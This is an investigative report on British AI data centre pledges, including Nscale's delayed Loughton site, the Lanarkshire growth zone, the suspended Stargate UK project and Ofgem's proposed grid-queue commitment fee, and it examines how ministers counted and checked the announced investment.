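ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026), a detailed Russian summary, does not mention Loughton. It reports that at the end of August Nscale had 7MW running in five data centres of its own, none of them in Britain. The first phase at Loughton would have been seven times as large as the five combined. Nscale rented the data centres that held most of its capacity, as CoreWeave did in Crawley. It had therefore become fairly good at installing GPUs in other companies' buildings, but had little experience as a company of opening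 large data centres of its own.

In the prospectus, Nscale warned that much of its promised revenue came from "a limited number of customers with large contracts". Microsoft had agreements worth $44bn running until 2033, and Anthropic, the American AI company, had one worth up to about $44.6bn. Together they made up about 85% of the total, according to Dina. A person familiar with the contracts told AFP that Loughton was only a small portion of Microsoft's contracts. This is consistent with the later figures, in which the total value of Nscale's contracts rose from just over $103bn in September to $105.8bn in the amended prospectus of 12 November, although Microsoft dropped Loughton in between.

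Nscale was tiny in January 2025, but by March 2026 it had raised just over $4.9bn, nearly twice its British pledge. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that the company's debt rose from $137.4m at the end of June to $5.5bn at the end of September. In the first nine months of 2026, Nscale lost $1.69bn on revenue of $307.5m. It also disclosed that Nvidia had committed $2bn to Nscale's latest convertible financing, twice the amount in the first filing.

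In March 2026 The Information reported on Nscale fundraising documents that forecast revenue of $1.5bn for the year, assuming a pending deal went through. To reach that, Nscale would have needed almost $1.2bn in the fourth quarter, about seven times what it earned in the third. Its expectations for Loughton may have been no more unrealistic than those for the rest of its business.

Nscale's overseas projects are much larger than its British one, and several have a named source of money, which Loughton seems to lack. Blackridge Research's *Nscale Raises $790 Million in Financing for Norway AI Data Center Expansion* lists five institutions that committed loans for Narvik. Nscale announced loans for two American sites in August 2026.

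| Site | Planned power | Known financing |
|---|---|---|
| Loughton, England | 50MW, later 90MW | £2bn pledged by Nscale; no loan announced |
| Narvik, Norway | 230MW | $790m of committed loans, with a further $790m possible |
| Sines, Portugal | 200MW in a second building | €695m of additional investment by Nscale |
| Ward County, Texas | About 275MW | Loan of up to $1.85bn |
| Madison, North Carolina | Up to 40MW | Loan of up to $1.2bn |
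| West Virginia | 1,350MW | About $70bn needed, at least $30bn still to raise in November |

The North Carolina site is smaller than Loughton's first phase but still obtained a loan of up to $1.2bn. Nscale is refitting an existing site there, so a lender can be more confident that it will open than at Loughton, which had no date for power. West Virginia is the exception in the table, with a huge contract but tens of billions of dollars still to find. Its estimated cost includes a gas power station, so Nscale intends to avoid the grid there too, on a far larger scale than it has discussed for Essex.

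The gap between Britain and the other countries widened between October 2025 and August 2026. The plan for Sines grew from 12,600 GPUs to more than 66,000, while the plan for Loughton stayed at 23,000. Nscale had no duty to favour Britain, and it makes sense for a neocloud to go where it can get electricity. Still, ministers treated Nscale as a national champion while it was putting most of its effort into other countries.

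### A grid failure or a premature promise

The Next Web made the case for blaming the grid in July, in a passage that Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) reproduces: "Nscale's problem is not really Nscale's. It is Britain's." Loughton was one of hundreds of data centres waiting for a connection. Nscale had a date for its power, a customer, planning permission and investors, but then lost the power, and no one has identified any fault on its part. Delays are common across the industry worldwide. Pratty cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that 26% of data centre capacity was delayed in 2025 and estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be late.

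This explains why the date slipped from 2027 to the 2030s, why Nscale looked for fuel cells and, most likely, why Microsoft left. It also explains why those things happened at Loughton while Microsoft kept its agreements in Norway, Portugal and the United States.

The late grid connection does not explain why the site was a scaffolding yard. In February 2026 Nscale was still publicly expecting power by the end of the year, so it should already have been building. Perhaps Nscale had heard privately that the connection would be late and held back to avoid paying for a building it could not use. That would have been sensible, but then it should not have told the Guardian that all was going as envisaged. If Nscale had not heard about a delay, the grid was not the reason the site was empty.

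A premature promise explains these earlier facts much better: the contract that DSIT could not confirm, the planning application thirteen months after the announcement, and the first slip into 2027. Nscale's flagship Norwegian site was also running six months late in October 2026, with 6.4MW of a planned 30MW in operation, Dina reported. On that evidence, Nscale would probably have opened Loughton months late, rather than years, even with a perfect grid connection.

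Nscale could fairly reply that developers have to announce projects early, because they need publicity to attract a customer and a customer to attract lenders. The approach worked here, since Microsoft joined eight months later. That is a good reason for a company to publish a hopeful date, but it does little to justify a government telling the public that the company had signed a contract to meet it.

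Ministers also had less excuse than Nscale for being surprised by problems with the grid. On the day they announced Loughton, they published Clifford's plan, which proposed AI Growth Zones largely because data centres were struggling to get power. Loughton was never in a zone, so it was not entitled to the help with electricity that the government thought such projects needed.

The most likely account is that Loughton was a real project with an opening date Nscale never had much chance of meeting. By February 2026 it could no longer open late that year, and the date had probably been unrealistic since the previous summer, when Nscale should have been applying for permission. It could still have opened in 2027 until the connection fell through. By December 2026 the project fit the critics' definition of phantom investment, since Essex had gained no data centre and none of the 250 permanent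 jobs. But the failure seems to have resulted from Nscale's overconfidence and bad luck, and there is no evidence that the company never meant to build.

Neither Nscale nor UK Power Networks has published the original connection offer, which could change that judgement. Nscale had a reasonable basis for its date if UK Power Networks had agreed, before the January 2025 promise, to supply the site by the end of 2026. In that case, the network operator failed to deliver the power on time. If Nscale had only applied for a connection by then, or had not yet applied, it was guessing when the site would have power.

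## Whether the other projects are being built

Narayan defended the pipeline in March 2026 by pointing to Lanarkshire and the North East rather than Loughton. By early December, DataVita was building only a small part of what ministers had announced in Lanarkshire, and OpenAI had suspended the best-known project in the North East.

### Lanarkshire's first buildings

The January announcement promised £8.2bn of private investment, including £1.5bn from CoreWeave, along with 3,400 jobs and more than 500MW of on-site power within four years. DSIT told the UK Parliament that the campus would cover 9,000 acres. In March DataVita had one data centre there, DV1, at Chapelhall near Airdrie. New Project Media's *DataVita receives approval from North Lanarkshire Council for DV3 data centre plans* gave its size as 24MW, while a trade report on the news site BeBeez said it could support up to 40MW. DV1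 was probably running at 24MW, and DataVita probably had consent to reach 40MW, which is 8% of 500MW.

North Lanarkshire Council's letter approving DataVita's next building, DV3, is dated 8 January 2026, three weeks before ministers created the growth zone. CoreWeave had chosen DataVita as its partner the previous September, according to Greenberg, in *US AI Firm Invests £1.5BN in Scottish Data Centre*. The zone's status therefore cannot have led to the permission or the partnership, although both companies may have hoped for that status. This part of the £8.2bn fits Portes's complaint that governments take credit for plans companies already had.

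The government has a better claim to credit for the finance. In August 2026 DataVita secured a loan of about £300m to expand DV1 and build DV3. The UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* says that three commercial banks lent £252.5m, and that the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed 80% of their share, or £202m. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which belongs to the Scottish government, lent another £35m without a guarantee. The National Wealth Fund's chief executive, Oliver Holbourn, said that private finance "can be difficult to secure for emerging infrastructure at this scale", so the banks might have refused without the state's help.

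The guarantee weakens Narayan's argument that the risk of failure is private. Six weeks after he made that argument to the Business and Trade Committee, public bodies were carrying the risk on up to £237m of a £300m loan. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if DataVita repays the loan, and it should be able to, because CoreWeave has leased the full capacity of both buildings for 15 years. But if CoreWeave stops paying rent, taxpayers may have to cover some of DataVita's debt.

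In September DataVita applied for planning permission in principle for DV4, a third, much larger building. Data Centre Review's *DataVita submits £850m DV4 plans in Scotland’s first AI Growth Zone* reports a cost of £849.6m and a capacity of 120MW, and suggests DV4 could be running by 2029 if the council approves it around the turn of the year.

| Part of the Lanarkshire plan | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
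|---|---|---|
| DV1 as it stood in March | 24MW | Running since before the zone existed |
| DV1 expansion | Up to 40MW in all | Financed and leased to CoreWeave; work under way |
| DV3 | Not published | Approved, financed and leased to CoreWeave; under construction |
| DV4 | Reportedly 120MW | Planning application submitted in September |
| Remaining data centres | Roughly 300MW | Planned |
| Wind and solar parks | More than 1GW | Planned |

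The DV4 application implies a cost of £7.1m per megawatt, excluding computers, while the figures Ofgem collected from developers average £9.5m. At those rates, the £300m loan would pay for 32MW to 42MW if it covers the whole cost of the work. At Nvidia's figure of £92,000 per GPU, CoreWeave's £1.5bn would buy about 16,000 GPUs, which would need roughly 35MW at the density planned for Loughton. CoreWeave's pledge is therefore about the right size for the buildings DataVita is putting up, which makes it more believable than most.

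DataVita's loan and CoreWeave's pledge account for at most £1.8bn of the £8.2bn, or 22%. The two sums may overlap, since CoreWeave counted leases in its first British pledge and its rent will repay the loan.

The number of permanent jobs expected is also well below what ministers promised. The Scottish National Investment Bank expects the DV1 expansion and DV3 to create about 600 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones, and DataVita's application gives 120 permanent jobs for DV4. That makes 220 permanent jobs, compared with the roughly 800 that ministers promised in AI work and running the data centres. Dell is moving its Scottish team to an office on the Lanarkshire campus, but this relocates existing jobs rather than creating new ones.

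Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, said in August that "the first facility completes this year". By early December, with a few weeks left in the year, there had been no report of an opening. Completing the building would not mean that CoreWeave's chips were running in it. In July a government spokesperson said Lanarkshire was set to be the first growth zone to have hardware installed. By August the official wording had changed to "among the first".

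### The July investigation into Lanarkshire's power

In early July 2026 the Guardian published its second investigation, by Aisha Down, and reported in the headline that the project had "no prospect of meeting renewables promise". In January the UK government had written that the zone's energy "will be drawn from on-site renewables". DataVita went further and called its planned system "grid positive", meaning that it would export more electricity than it took. The Herald's *Secret talks ahead of planned Lanarkshire AI data centre* quotes the company's website, which described 800MW of wind turbines, more than 400MW of solar panels and 2,400 megawatt-hours of batteries. Private wires would carry the power to the data centres without using the public network.

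*Big Tech and the Myths of the Green Data Centre* (McCail, 2026) quotes Down's comparison of the planned wind farm with Whitelee, Britain's largest onshore wind farm, which covers an area half the size of Bristol. The Lanarkshire project would need about one and a half times as much wind power as Whitelee. At the same spacing, its turbines would spread over about 80 square kilometres, while the campus described to Parliament covers 36 square kilometres (9,000 acres). DataVita would therefore have to put many of the turbines on other people's land, so "on-site" would be a loose description of them.

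The turbines and panels would also produce far less than their combined 1.2GW most of the time. Over a year, British onshore wind farms typically produce a little over a quarter of their maximum output, and Scottish solar farms about a tenth. At those rates, the Lanarkshire project would average about 250MW, half of what 500MW of data centres would use at full load. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which opposes the project, also estimated half in Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'*. Full batteries could run the data centres for just under five hours, but calm winter weather can last for days.

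The scheme could still be grid positive for a time if DataVita built the wind farm first and the data centres gradually. Instead, it is building the data centres first, while the energy parks are still plans.

Documents that the Guardian obtained under freedom of information law suggested that officials had known about the difficulty early on. In January ministers had announced a site powered by its own renewables. In February John Swinney, Scotland's first minister, wrote to Quinn that "power provision remains a key issue" and promised to help secure "timely grid connections". The letter shows that the project needed a grid connection, which the January announcement left out. It does not prove that DataVita never meant to build the turbines, because even a data centre with its own wind farm would normally want the grid as a backup.

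DataVita replied that its energy strategy combined new renewable generation and private wires with "intelligent connection to Scotland's electricity system". According to Prolific North, the UK government confirmed that the site would connect to the grid and said renewables would still meet its needs "overwhelmingly". In August the government said this was "thanks to Scotland's low-carbon energy mix". That is a much weaker promise, because the developer of any data centre in Scotland could say the same without building any turbines.

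The 2030 date becomes doubtful once Lanarkshire depends on the grid. Prolific North puts the queue for new connections at eight to ten years, so an applicant joining in July 2026 would get power between 2034 and 2036. Growth zones get priority, so DataVita may wait less. It will also need transformers, which take 128 weeks to arrive on average, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate in Data Centre Magazine's *What is CoreWeave and DataVita's AI Data Centre Challenge?* An order placed in July 2026 would arrive around the end of 2028. Shilpika Gautam, who runs the energy infrastructure company Opna, says manufacturers serve network operators first and that a single data centre can wait four years. If DataVita waited that long from July 2026, it would miss January 2030 even if its grid connection were ready.

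There is still a good argument for putting data centres in Scotland. Scottish wind farms received about £343m in 2025 to generate less because the grid could not carry all their power. A data centre in the right place could use some of that electricity. But outsiders cannot check how well the Lanarkshire plan would do this, because the Scottish Government, citing commercial grounds, withheld the application for growth zone status from its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence* (2026).

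In the same month as the investigation appeared, the national council of the Scottish National Party (SNP), which governs Scotland, voted to freeze all new data centres. Stan (2026), in *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*, considered the decision a danger to the Lanarkshire zone. The motion cited 24 very large projects whose combined demand would exceed one and a half times Scotland's peak electricity use, according to the law firm CMS.

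A party vote does not bind ministers, and the Scottish government chose a milder measure. Since 17 August, councils have had to notify it of applications for data centres above 50MW. On 18 August, Scotland's economy secretary, Stephen Flynn, welcomed DataVita's loan and repeated the figures of 3,400 jobs and more than £8bn.

### Stargate UK

Under the plan for Stargate UK, Nvidia was to supply GPUs, Nscale was to install and run them, and OpenAI was to rent the computing power for its models. But OpenAI had agreed only to consider renting the GPUs, and it suspended the project by mid-April, about two weeks after the deadline for the first GPUs.

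Pratty reported that OpenAI gave the high cost of energy as its reason. This is plausible, since Prolific North describes British electricity as more expensive for data centres than anywhere else in Europe. If the initial 8,000 GPUs needed as much power per GPU as Loughton's, they would draw about 17MW and use 152 million kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous operation. If British power cost 10p more per kilowatt-hour than elsewhere, OpenAI would pay about £15m extra a year.

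The GPUs would cost far more than that, about £736m at Nvidia's figure, or £184m a year if they last four years. The extra £15m would add only about 8% to that annual cost. OpenAI could also have looked up British electricity prices before it announced the project in September 2025. But a company that can rent computers in many countries doesn't need a large difference in cost to go elsewhere, especially if it has signed nothing. High prices probably did influence the decision, but OpenAI could easily act on them because its commitment was weak.

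The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently not visited the North East site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). A tenant can reasonably leave site inspections to the data centre's operator, but OpenAI was the project's main customer, and one would expect somebody to look at the land before ministers presented the scheme as a national achievement.

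The Guardian also investigated the sum that ministers attached to the area. According to CMS, it found that £20bn of a "potential" £30bn for a site in North Tyneside was "totally hypothetical". CMS describes the £30bn as an investment by OpenAI, although OpenAI gave no figure when it announced Stargate UK.

The government seems to have left the hypothetical £20bn of the North East's £30bn out of its £28.2bn total for the growth zones, since £30bn alone would exceed that total. The remaining £10bn, plus £10bn for South Wales and £8.2bn for Lanarkshire, makes exactly £28.2bn. This may be a coincidence, but if the government did calculate the total this way, Stargate's suspension did not reduce it, and Culham and North Wales never contributed to it.

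Narayan mentioned "spades in the ground" in the North East but did not name the site. The zone includes more than OpenAI's project, so it is unclear what they were for. By early December, reportedly no GPUs for Stargate UK had gone into service, and OpenAI had not announced that it was resuming the project.

Nscale has since found a different way to expand in Britain. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that in June Nscale and BT, the telecoms company, announced AI data centres at three existing BT sites. Using existing sites should save time, as it did for CoreWeave in Crawley, if they have enough spare power.

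### The five growth zones compared

In July, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee why each of the five zones was in its particular location, but he did not say how much progress each had made. South Wales, for example, has a cluster of companies that make specialised semiconductors. In the table, "not stated" means that neither his account nor the January 2026 announcements included the information.

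| Zone | Promised capacity or investment | Planning status | Power | Work on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham | 100MW, perhaps 500MW later | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| North East | Up to 31,000 GPUs for OpenAI (about 67MW), among other projects | Not stated | OpenAI cited high energy costs | Some reported in March, at an unnamed site; OpenAI's part suspended |
| South Wales | £10bn of planned investment; capacity not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
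| North Wales | Not stated | Not stated | Hopes for small modular reactors | Not stated |
| Lanarkshire | 500MW | DV3 approved; DV4 awaiting a decision | On-site renewables planned, with a grid connection | DV1 expansion and DV3 under construction |

The gaps make Narayan's pipeline hard to verify, though work may still be under way, because a developer can prepare a site for years without a minister mentioning it. Only Lanarkshire, the last of the five to become a growth zone, has a named building under construction, a lender and a tenant.

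North Wales may have the longest wait for its intended power supply, which is small modular reactors. These are nuclear reactors whose sections would be made in a factory and assembled on site. Britain has none in operation, so a data centre that opens in North Wales in the next few years will need electricity from somewhere else.

There is also little evidence so far that growth zone status has sped up planning, according to an analysis cited by Data Centre Review. It considered Lanarkshire more likely to succeed than some of the other zones because DataVita was almost certain to expand there anyway. Apart from the loan guarantee, the policy may therefore have made the least difference in Lanarkshire, which is the most advanced zone.

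### Computers that are running

Some announced projects have opened, including CoreWeave's sites in Crawley and Docklands, as Lightwave's *CoreWeave’s initial UK data centers are now operational* (2025) also reported. The other projects that have opened are public research machines, which companies did not have to finance.

The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,400 Nvidia chips. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs it, writes that the start-up Prima Mente is using it to build AI models for research on Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and motor neurone disease. Another company, Doubleword, is running finished AI models on it, at a cost Hazell puts at 90% to 95% below that of other leading providers. Isambard-AI has less than a quarter of the chips Nscale planned for Loughton, but researchers and start-ups can use it now.

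Cambridge launched Zenith, an upgrade to an earlier supercomputer called Dawn, in June 2026. Dell built it with the chip company AMD, and it has about six times Dawn's performance. In January ministers had told Parliament that they were committed to a sixfold increase in Cambridge's capacity by the spring. Zenith provided about that increase, close to the promised date.

DSIT and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, put £36m into a specific machine at one university, so anyone can compare the result with the planned budget, date and performance. Ministers control none of these when they announce a private company's pledge, and the company can usually reduce its plans without owing the government anything.

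Zenith was a much easier project than Loughton, though. Cambridge already had a supercomputer, and £36m would pay for only about 390 GPUs at Nvidia's figure. The next public machines are far larger. The government has promised £750m for a national AI supercomputer due to start running in 2030, and another £750m for one in Edinburgh. Public money makes these projects easier to check, but they are still plans that the government could delay or cancel.

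A private pledge can be specific too. In June the neocloud Nebius committed about £1.7bn to increase its British AI capacity to 65MW by 2027. That is about £26m per megawatt, which matches Bernstein's estimate of the full cost of an AI data centre, so the sum is realistic. By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether Nebius has 65MW. Few of the earlier announcements gave a sum, a capacity and a date that were as consistent with each other.

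### How British delays compare

Data centres are often late around the world. Sightline Climate estimates that 30% to 50% of the capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be late, citing power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. All three problems are also present in Lanarkshire.

Three of the British projects discussed here were due to open private capacity in 2026. Nscale originally planned 50MW at Loughton, and Stargate UK might have reached 17MW. DataVita's first facility may add about 16MW, if it is the expansion of DV1 from 24MW to 40MW. On these figures, the Nscale and Stargate UK projects account for about 80% of the capacity, and both are late or suspended. That share is well above Sightline's range, and DataVita has yet to confirm that its own capacity is finished.

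The comparison exaggerates the difference. Loughton makes up three-fifths of the British figure, and without it the share running late falls to about half, which is the top of Sightline's range. A fair national rate would have to count every British data centre due in 2026, including ordinary ones that opened without attracting attention.

Sightline's percentages also do not distinguish between a delay of three months and one of five years, and Britain's delays may be longer than those elsewhere. A shortage of transformers affects developers in most countries, but in Britain an eight-to-ten-year wait for a grid connection can outlast two generations of GPUs. Nscale's Norwegian data centre was late but at least partly running by October 2026, while Loughton may not be even partly running until the 2030s.

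## Who checks a pledge

DSIT took its investment figures from the companies and admitted to the Guardian in March 2026 that it did not audit them. It also said it had no mechanism for reviewing Nscale's $2.5bn. Narayan named no other procedure in his written answer later that month. Other bodies check data centre projects, but they mostly look at land, planning or power, not at the sum a minister announces.

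### Whether a department should audit private plans

DSIT's position has a reasonable defence. The companies own the money and, as Narayan pointed out in April, make the decisions about spending it. A department has no general right to inspect a company's budget. An auditor could do little with most pledges anyway, because auditors mainly check what has already happened. A company can sincerely intend to spend £2bn by 2028 and then fail to. Official approval might even do harm if lenders took it to mean that the state backed the project.

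The case against DSIT rests on how ministers used the figures. On 13 November 2025 a minister told Parliament that "we have secured over 70 billion" of investment in AI infrastructure over the previous twelve months (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Eleven weeks later, after the Lanarkshire announcement added £8.2bn, DSIT gave a lower total of £68bn since January 2025. The different starting dates may explain the drop.

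Ministers also take credit for pledges in other industries. In its review of the Industrial Strategy's first year, the UK Government listed "more than £380bn of private sector commitments" among its achievements and linked them to over 155,000 jobs. A government that takes credit for a sum cannot easily treat checking it as someone else's job. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* was more careful with the £28.2bn for the growth zones and the jobs attached to it, noting that the figures "principally describe commitments".

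Officials could have caught most of the errors in the announcements by emailing the companies a few questions, without a full audit. Before announcing that Nscale had signed a contract, they could have asked for a copy. They could also have asked each company how much of its sum was for running costs and whether it had announced any of the money before.

DSIT counted AI investment by adding up what companies said they hoped to invest. It was much stricter with its official statistics, which it produced under the UK Statistics Authority's code of practice. One series counts the premises that have received a gigabit-capable broadband connection through a government subsidy, according to a DSIT update on its statistical work. The department revises the figures when better information arrives.

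The Department for Business and Trade also had a stricter method for foreign investment. Its annual results were official statistics, and officials checked each project against set criteria before counting it. The results gave the number of projects and the new jobs expected within three years, and separated projects the department had supported from those it had not. Counting projects also makes it harder to count the same money twice, because repeated press releases about one data centre still refer to a single project.

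That method would still have missed some problems, because the job figures were companies' forecasts and, as Portes objects, a project that the department supported might have come to Britain anyway. But readers could find out what the department had counted and how. Judging by its name, Burnham's new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has inherited this method along with DSIT's work, so it could assess AI pledges without devising a new one.

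### Auditors, statisticians and MPs

The National Audit Office (NAO) examines how government departments spend public money and reports to Parliament. It has no duty to check how Microsoft or Nscale spends its own money. According to *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), the office's main concern with AI is whether the public can trust its use in public services. The NAO does not appear to have reported on the private pledges. It would have good grounds to examine the growth zones, however, because taxpayers now back £202m of DataVita's bank loans. It could hardly judge what the public got in return without asking which investments the zones had brought about.

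The UK Statistics Authority, whose regulatory arm is the Office for Statistics Regulation, deals with complaints about how ministers use numbers. In August 2026 its interim chair, Young (2026), answered a complaint from the shadow defence secretary, James Cartlidge, about a government post on X that claimed a £270bn increase in defence spending. The reply took nine weeks. Anyone could complain about the £100bn or £68bn figure in the same way, but no ruling on either is publicly known. A complaint would probably focus on the missing list of projects and the word "attracted", because the authority expects ministers to say where their figures come from.

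MPs have got further by asking questions. At the Business and Trade Committee's hearing in July, Narayan estimated the chips' share of a data centre's value, a figure that no press release about the pledges had mentioned. The committee can also send for papers, so it could ask for the spreadsheet behind "DSIT Analysis, 2026".

The House of Commons Library, which researches policy for MPs, published the briefing *Data centres* in November (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). It describes a £10bn campus at Blyth in Northumberland that should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25m. Blyth is in the North East growth zone, so the campus may well account for the £10bn that the £28.2bn total seems to include for that zone.

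### Checks that attach a cost

Developers face other checks unrelated to ministers' announcements. Some cost a company money if its promise is false or it does nothing to keep it.

A land purchase is the simplest part of a pledge to check. A buyer has to register the purchase, and for a few pounds anyone can see who owns a registered site in England or Wales. Buying land ties up capital, so it is better evidence than a press release, though it does not oblige the owner to build.

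Planning permission costs money to obtain, and in England it normally lapses after three years unless the developer starts work. A small amount of work can be enough to keep it valid. The larger weakness is that permission belongs to the land, so a developer can sell the two together. Ofgem reports that a site's value rises significantly once it has both planning permission and a grid connection. A company that never intends to build can therefore profit from getting permission, even though the check should deter such companies.

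Securities law carries heavier penalties. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus such as Nscale's, but only if the statement is material, meaning important enough to affect a decision to buy the shares. A 50MW site in Essex may matter very little to someone valuing a company with more than $100bn of contracts, even if it matters a great deal to a British minister. The law also protects only investors, so a resident of Loughton who was promised 250 jobs has no claim under it.

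The remaining check is the grid connection. Every large data centre needs a lot of power, and a developer cannot get it just by announcing a project. A charge for holding a place in the connection queue could therefore separate serious projects from idle ones better than the other checks. Ofgem found that getting and keeping a place currently costs relatively little.

### Ofgem's commitment fee

Developers held connection offers for 41GW of demand in November 2024 and 125GW in June 2025. Great Britain's peak demand is 45GW. Most of the growth came from data centres, although Ofgem gave their share as both "at least 80GWs" and about 73GW in the same press release. The 73GW figure covers around 315 projects, 206 of them at least 100MW. Building them all would cost £693bn, about 23% of Britain's annual GDP, and the £693bn probably excludes most of the computers.

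Few people expect this to happen. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans the grid, says the pipeline "is likely to significantly overstate peak data centre demand". The industry newsletter *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) compares the 73GW with NESO's forecast that 8.7GW of data centres will be connected in 2036. About 2GW is already connected, so NESO expects growth over the next decade equal to roughly 9% of the queue.

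Ofgem attributes the queue mainly to the trade in "powered land". Some developers find sites, get planning permission and a grid connection, and sell the package to a company that will build. They can hold many places in the queue and make a good return by selling one or two. Other developers have changed their plans to follow demand. Between May 2024 and August 2025, at least 9GW of connection requests switched from batteries to data centres.

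On 29 July 2026 Ofgem proposed to charge for this. A developer with a data centre of 40MW or more would have to put up security when it accepted a connection offer, either in cash or through a guarantee from a bank or a qualifying company. It would get the security back when the site was connected and lose it if the project left the queue early. Ofgem would pass forfeited money to consumers through lower network charges. The formula is:

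fee = capacity in MW × £9.5m × a percentage between 2.5% and 7.5%

The £9.5m is the average building cost per megawatt that developers reported, so the fee comes to between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt.

| Size of connection | Fee at 2.5% | Fee at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 39MW | £0 | £0 |
| 90MW (Loughton) | £21.4m | £64.1m |
| 120MW (the reported size of DV4) | £28.5m | £85.5m |
| 500MW (the whole Lanarkshire plan) | £118.8m | £356.3m |

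The fee would cost a speculator much more than a builder. Suppose a developer holds ten sites of 100MW each and hopes to sell one. At the lowest rate it would have to secure £237.5m, and it would lose about £214m of that when it gave up the other nine. A company that built all ten would get everything back and pay only the cost of financing the money in the meantime.

The fee would have seriously tested Nscale's promise at Loughton in January 2025, when ministers were relying on it most. Nscale had then raised $155m, about £124m, and the security for 90MW would have taken between a sixth and a half of that. A bank or a large customer would probably have had to help, and either would have wanted to know when the power was coming. By March 2026 Nscale had raised $4.9bn and could easily have paid.

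Slow grid connections can also hold up a developer, as may have happened to Nscale. Ofgem modelled a 100MW data centre that would earn 14.7% a year without the fee. The return would fall to 14.5% with a 2.5% fee and a connection in 2029, and to 13% with a 7.5% fee and a connection in 2035, because the developer's cash would be locked up for years. Honest developers who wait longest would therefore lose most, through no fault of their own. Ofgem replies that viable projects should connect sooner once others leave the queue. It has some evidence for this, since earlier reforms to the connections process brought forward about 7.8GW of projects by an average of six years.

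The proposed fee is high by international standards. Ofgem cites charges of about €40,000 per megawatt in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and $70,000 in Georgia, so even the lowest proposed British rate is several times higher. It says the Spanish charge seems to have had little effect on the queue there. But the British fee is only between 0.7% and 2% of the full cost of an AI data centre, including chips, based on Foxconn's figure of about £35m per megawatt.

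Some developers might have to put up less security than they do now. Projects that connect to the high-voltage network must already guarantee the cost of the network works they require. In a sample of 19 data centres, Ofgem found that these guarantees averaged 11.2% of building costs, which is hard to reconcile with its view that a place in the queue is cheap. A separate rule change, which Ofgem has yet to approve, would cut the average to 0.2% at the outset. The new fee would bring the total to between 2.7% and 7.7%. But existing guarantees range from 0.9% to 46%, because they depend on how much work each site needs, and a flat fee would fall most heavily on developers who now guarantee very little.

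Developers would also have to show progress or risk losing their place:

- Within six months of signing a connection agreement, they would need evidence of a likely user for the computing power, such as a memorandum of understanding.
- They would later have to show that they had ordered equipment with long delivery times.
- Between nine and eighteen months before connection, they would have to prove that they had the money and the technical ability to finish. A developer that planned to lease or sell the site would also need a binding contract, which Ofgem would prefer to cover at least 20% of the computing capacity for at least a year.

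These tests would have sorted the disputed projects fairly well. DataVita would pass easily, because CoreWeave has leased two of its buildings for 15 years. OpenAI's promise to "explore offtake" might have met the first test but could not have met the last. Loughton would have passed while Microsoft was its customer, but would now need another. The tests' weakness is timing, because a site due to connect at the start of 2035 would not need a binding customer until mid-2033, long after the minister who announced it had left the job.

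Of the 120 responses to Ofgem's earlier call for views, 63% favoured some kind of fee. Only 18 respondents supported the single payment that Ofgem chose, while 31 preferred a version that returned the money in stages and 36 preferred one that increased the security over time. Ofgem chose the single payment partly because it is the simplest to run and the strongest deterrent at the start.

The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem said it would decide later in 2026. Anthony at GridteamAI still described the fee as a proposal on 20 November, and no decision had been reported by early December. Green (2026) reported in September, in *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog*, that Ofgem was also minded to approve a financial commitment for battery projects in the queue. In *Government to tackle speculative demand grid connection requests*, the UK Government also promised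 stricter conditions for joining and staying in the queue.

If Ofgem goes ahead, the fee would apply to existing projects, except those within six months of connection. Developers who had already signed a connection agreement would have three months to put up the security. Anyone who withdrew before the fee took effect would pay nothing, so the number of withdrawals around its introduction should show how many of the 315 projects their owners believe in.

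Even so, the fee depends on the megawatts a company applies for, not the investment it announces. A company could announce £10bn, apply for 39MW and pay no fee. Ofgem intends to watch for applications that cluster just below the threshold, but it has no reason to check whether a minister's investment total is right.

### What a public register would record

The disputes over Loughton, Lanarkshire and Stargate UK lasted for months largely because basic facts were missing or scattered. A public register of pledges could put them in one place. It would need one entry for each project, so that the same computers were not counted under both a national promise such as Microsoft's and a local scheme such as Loughton.

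| What the register would record | Evidence | Dispute it would have helped to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The sum for each year, divided into buildings, computers and running costs | A budget approved by the company's board | How much of Microsoft's £22bn was capital spending |
| Earlier announcements of the same money | A link to the earlier entry | CoreWeave's £1.5bn in the Lanarkshire total |
| Contracts signed | Type, date and the other party | Whether Nscale had a contract to build at Loughton |
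| Land and planning | Title number and application number | Whether work could start at Loughton |
| Power | Capacity, date and any security posted | When Loughton would get its 90MW |
| Customers | Binding contract, non-binding agreement or none | How firmly OpenAI was committed to Stargate UK |
| Jobs | Staff on site, with construction workers and relocated staff listed separately | What the 3,400 jobs in Lanarkshire consisted of |
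| Progress | Money spent and megawatts running, updated every year | How much of the £68bn was real by March 2026 |

The register would also have to keep its old entries, including those for cancelled projects. Without them, nobody could work out what share of pledges companies had kept, which is the best guide to how far to trust the next pledge.

Much of the information already exists. In March 2026 NESO required developers in the high-voltage queue to provide details of their projects. Ofgem's cost estimates draw on 150 of the replies and another 50 from local networks, and Ofgem also compared what developers told the networks with their records at Companies House. Other public bodies were therefore collecting cost estimates for about 200 data centres while DSIT was telling the Guardian that it had no mechanism for reviewing Nscale's total. HM Treasury's covenant will require strategic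 data centres to publish annual reports on their energy and water use, which would make it easy to see whether a site said to be operating is using any electricity.

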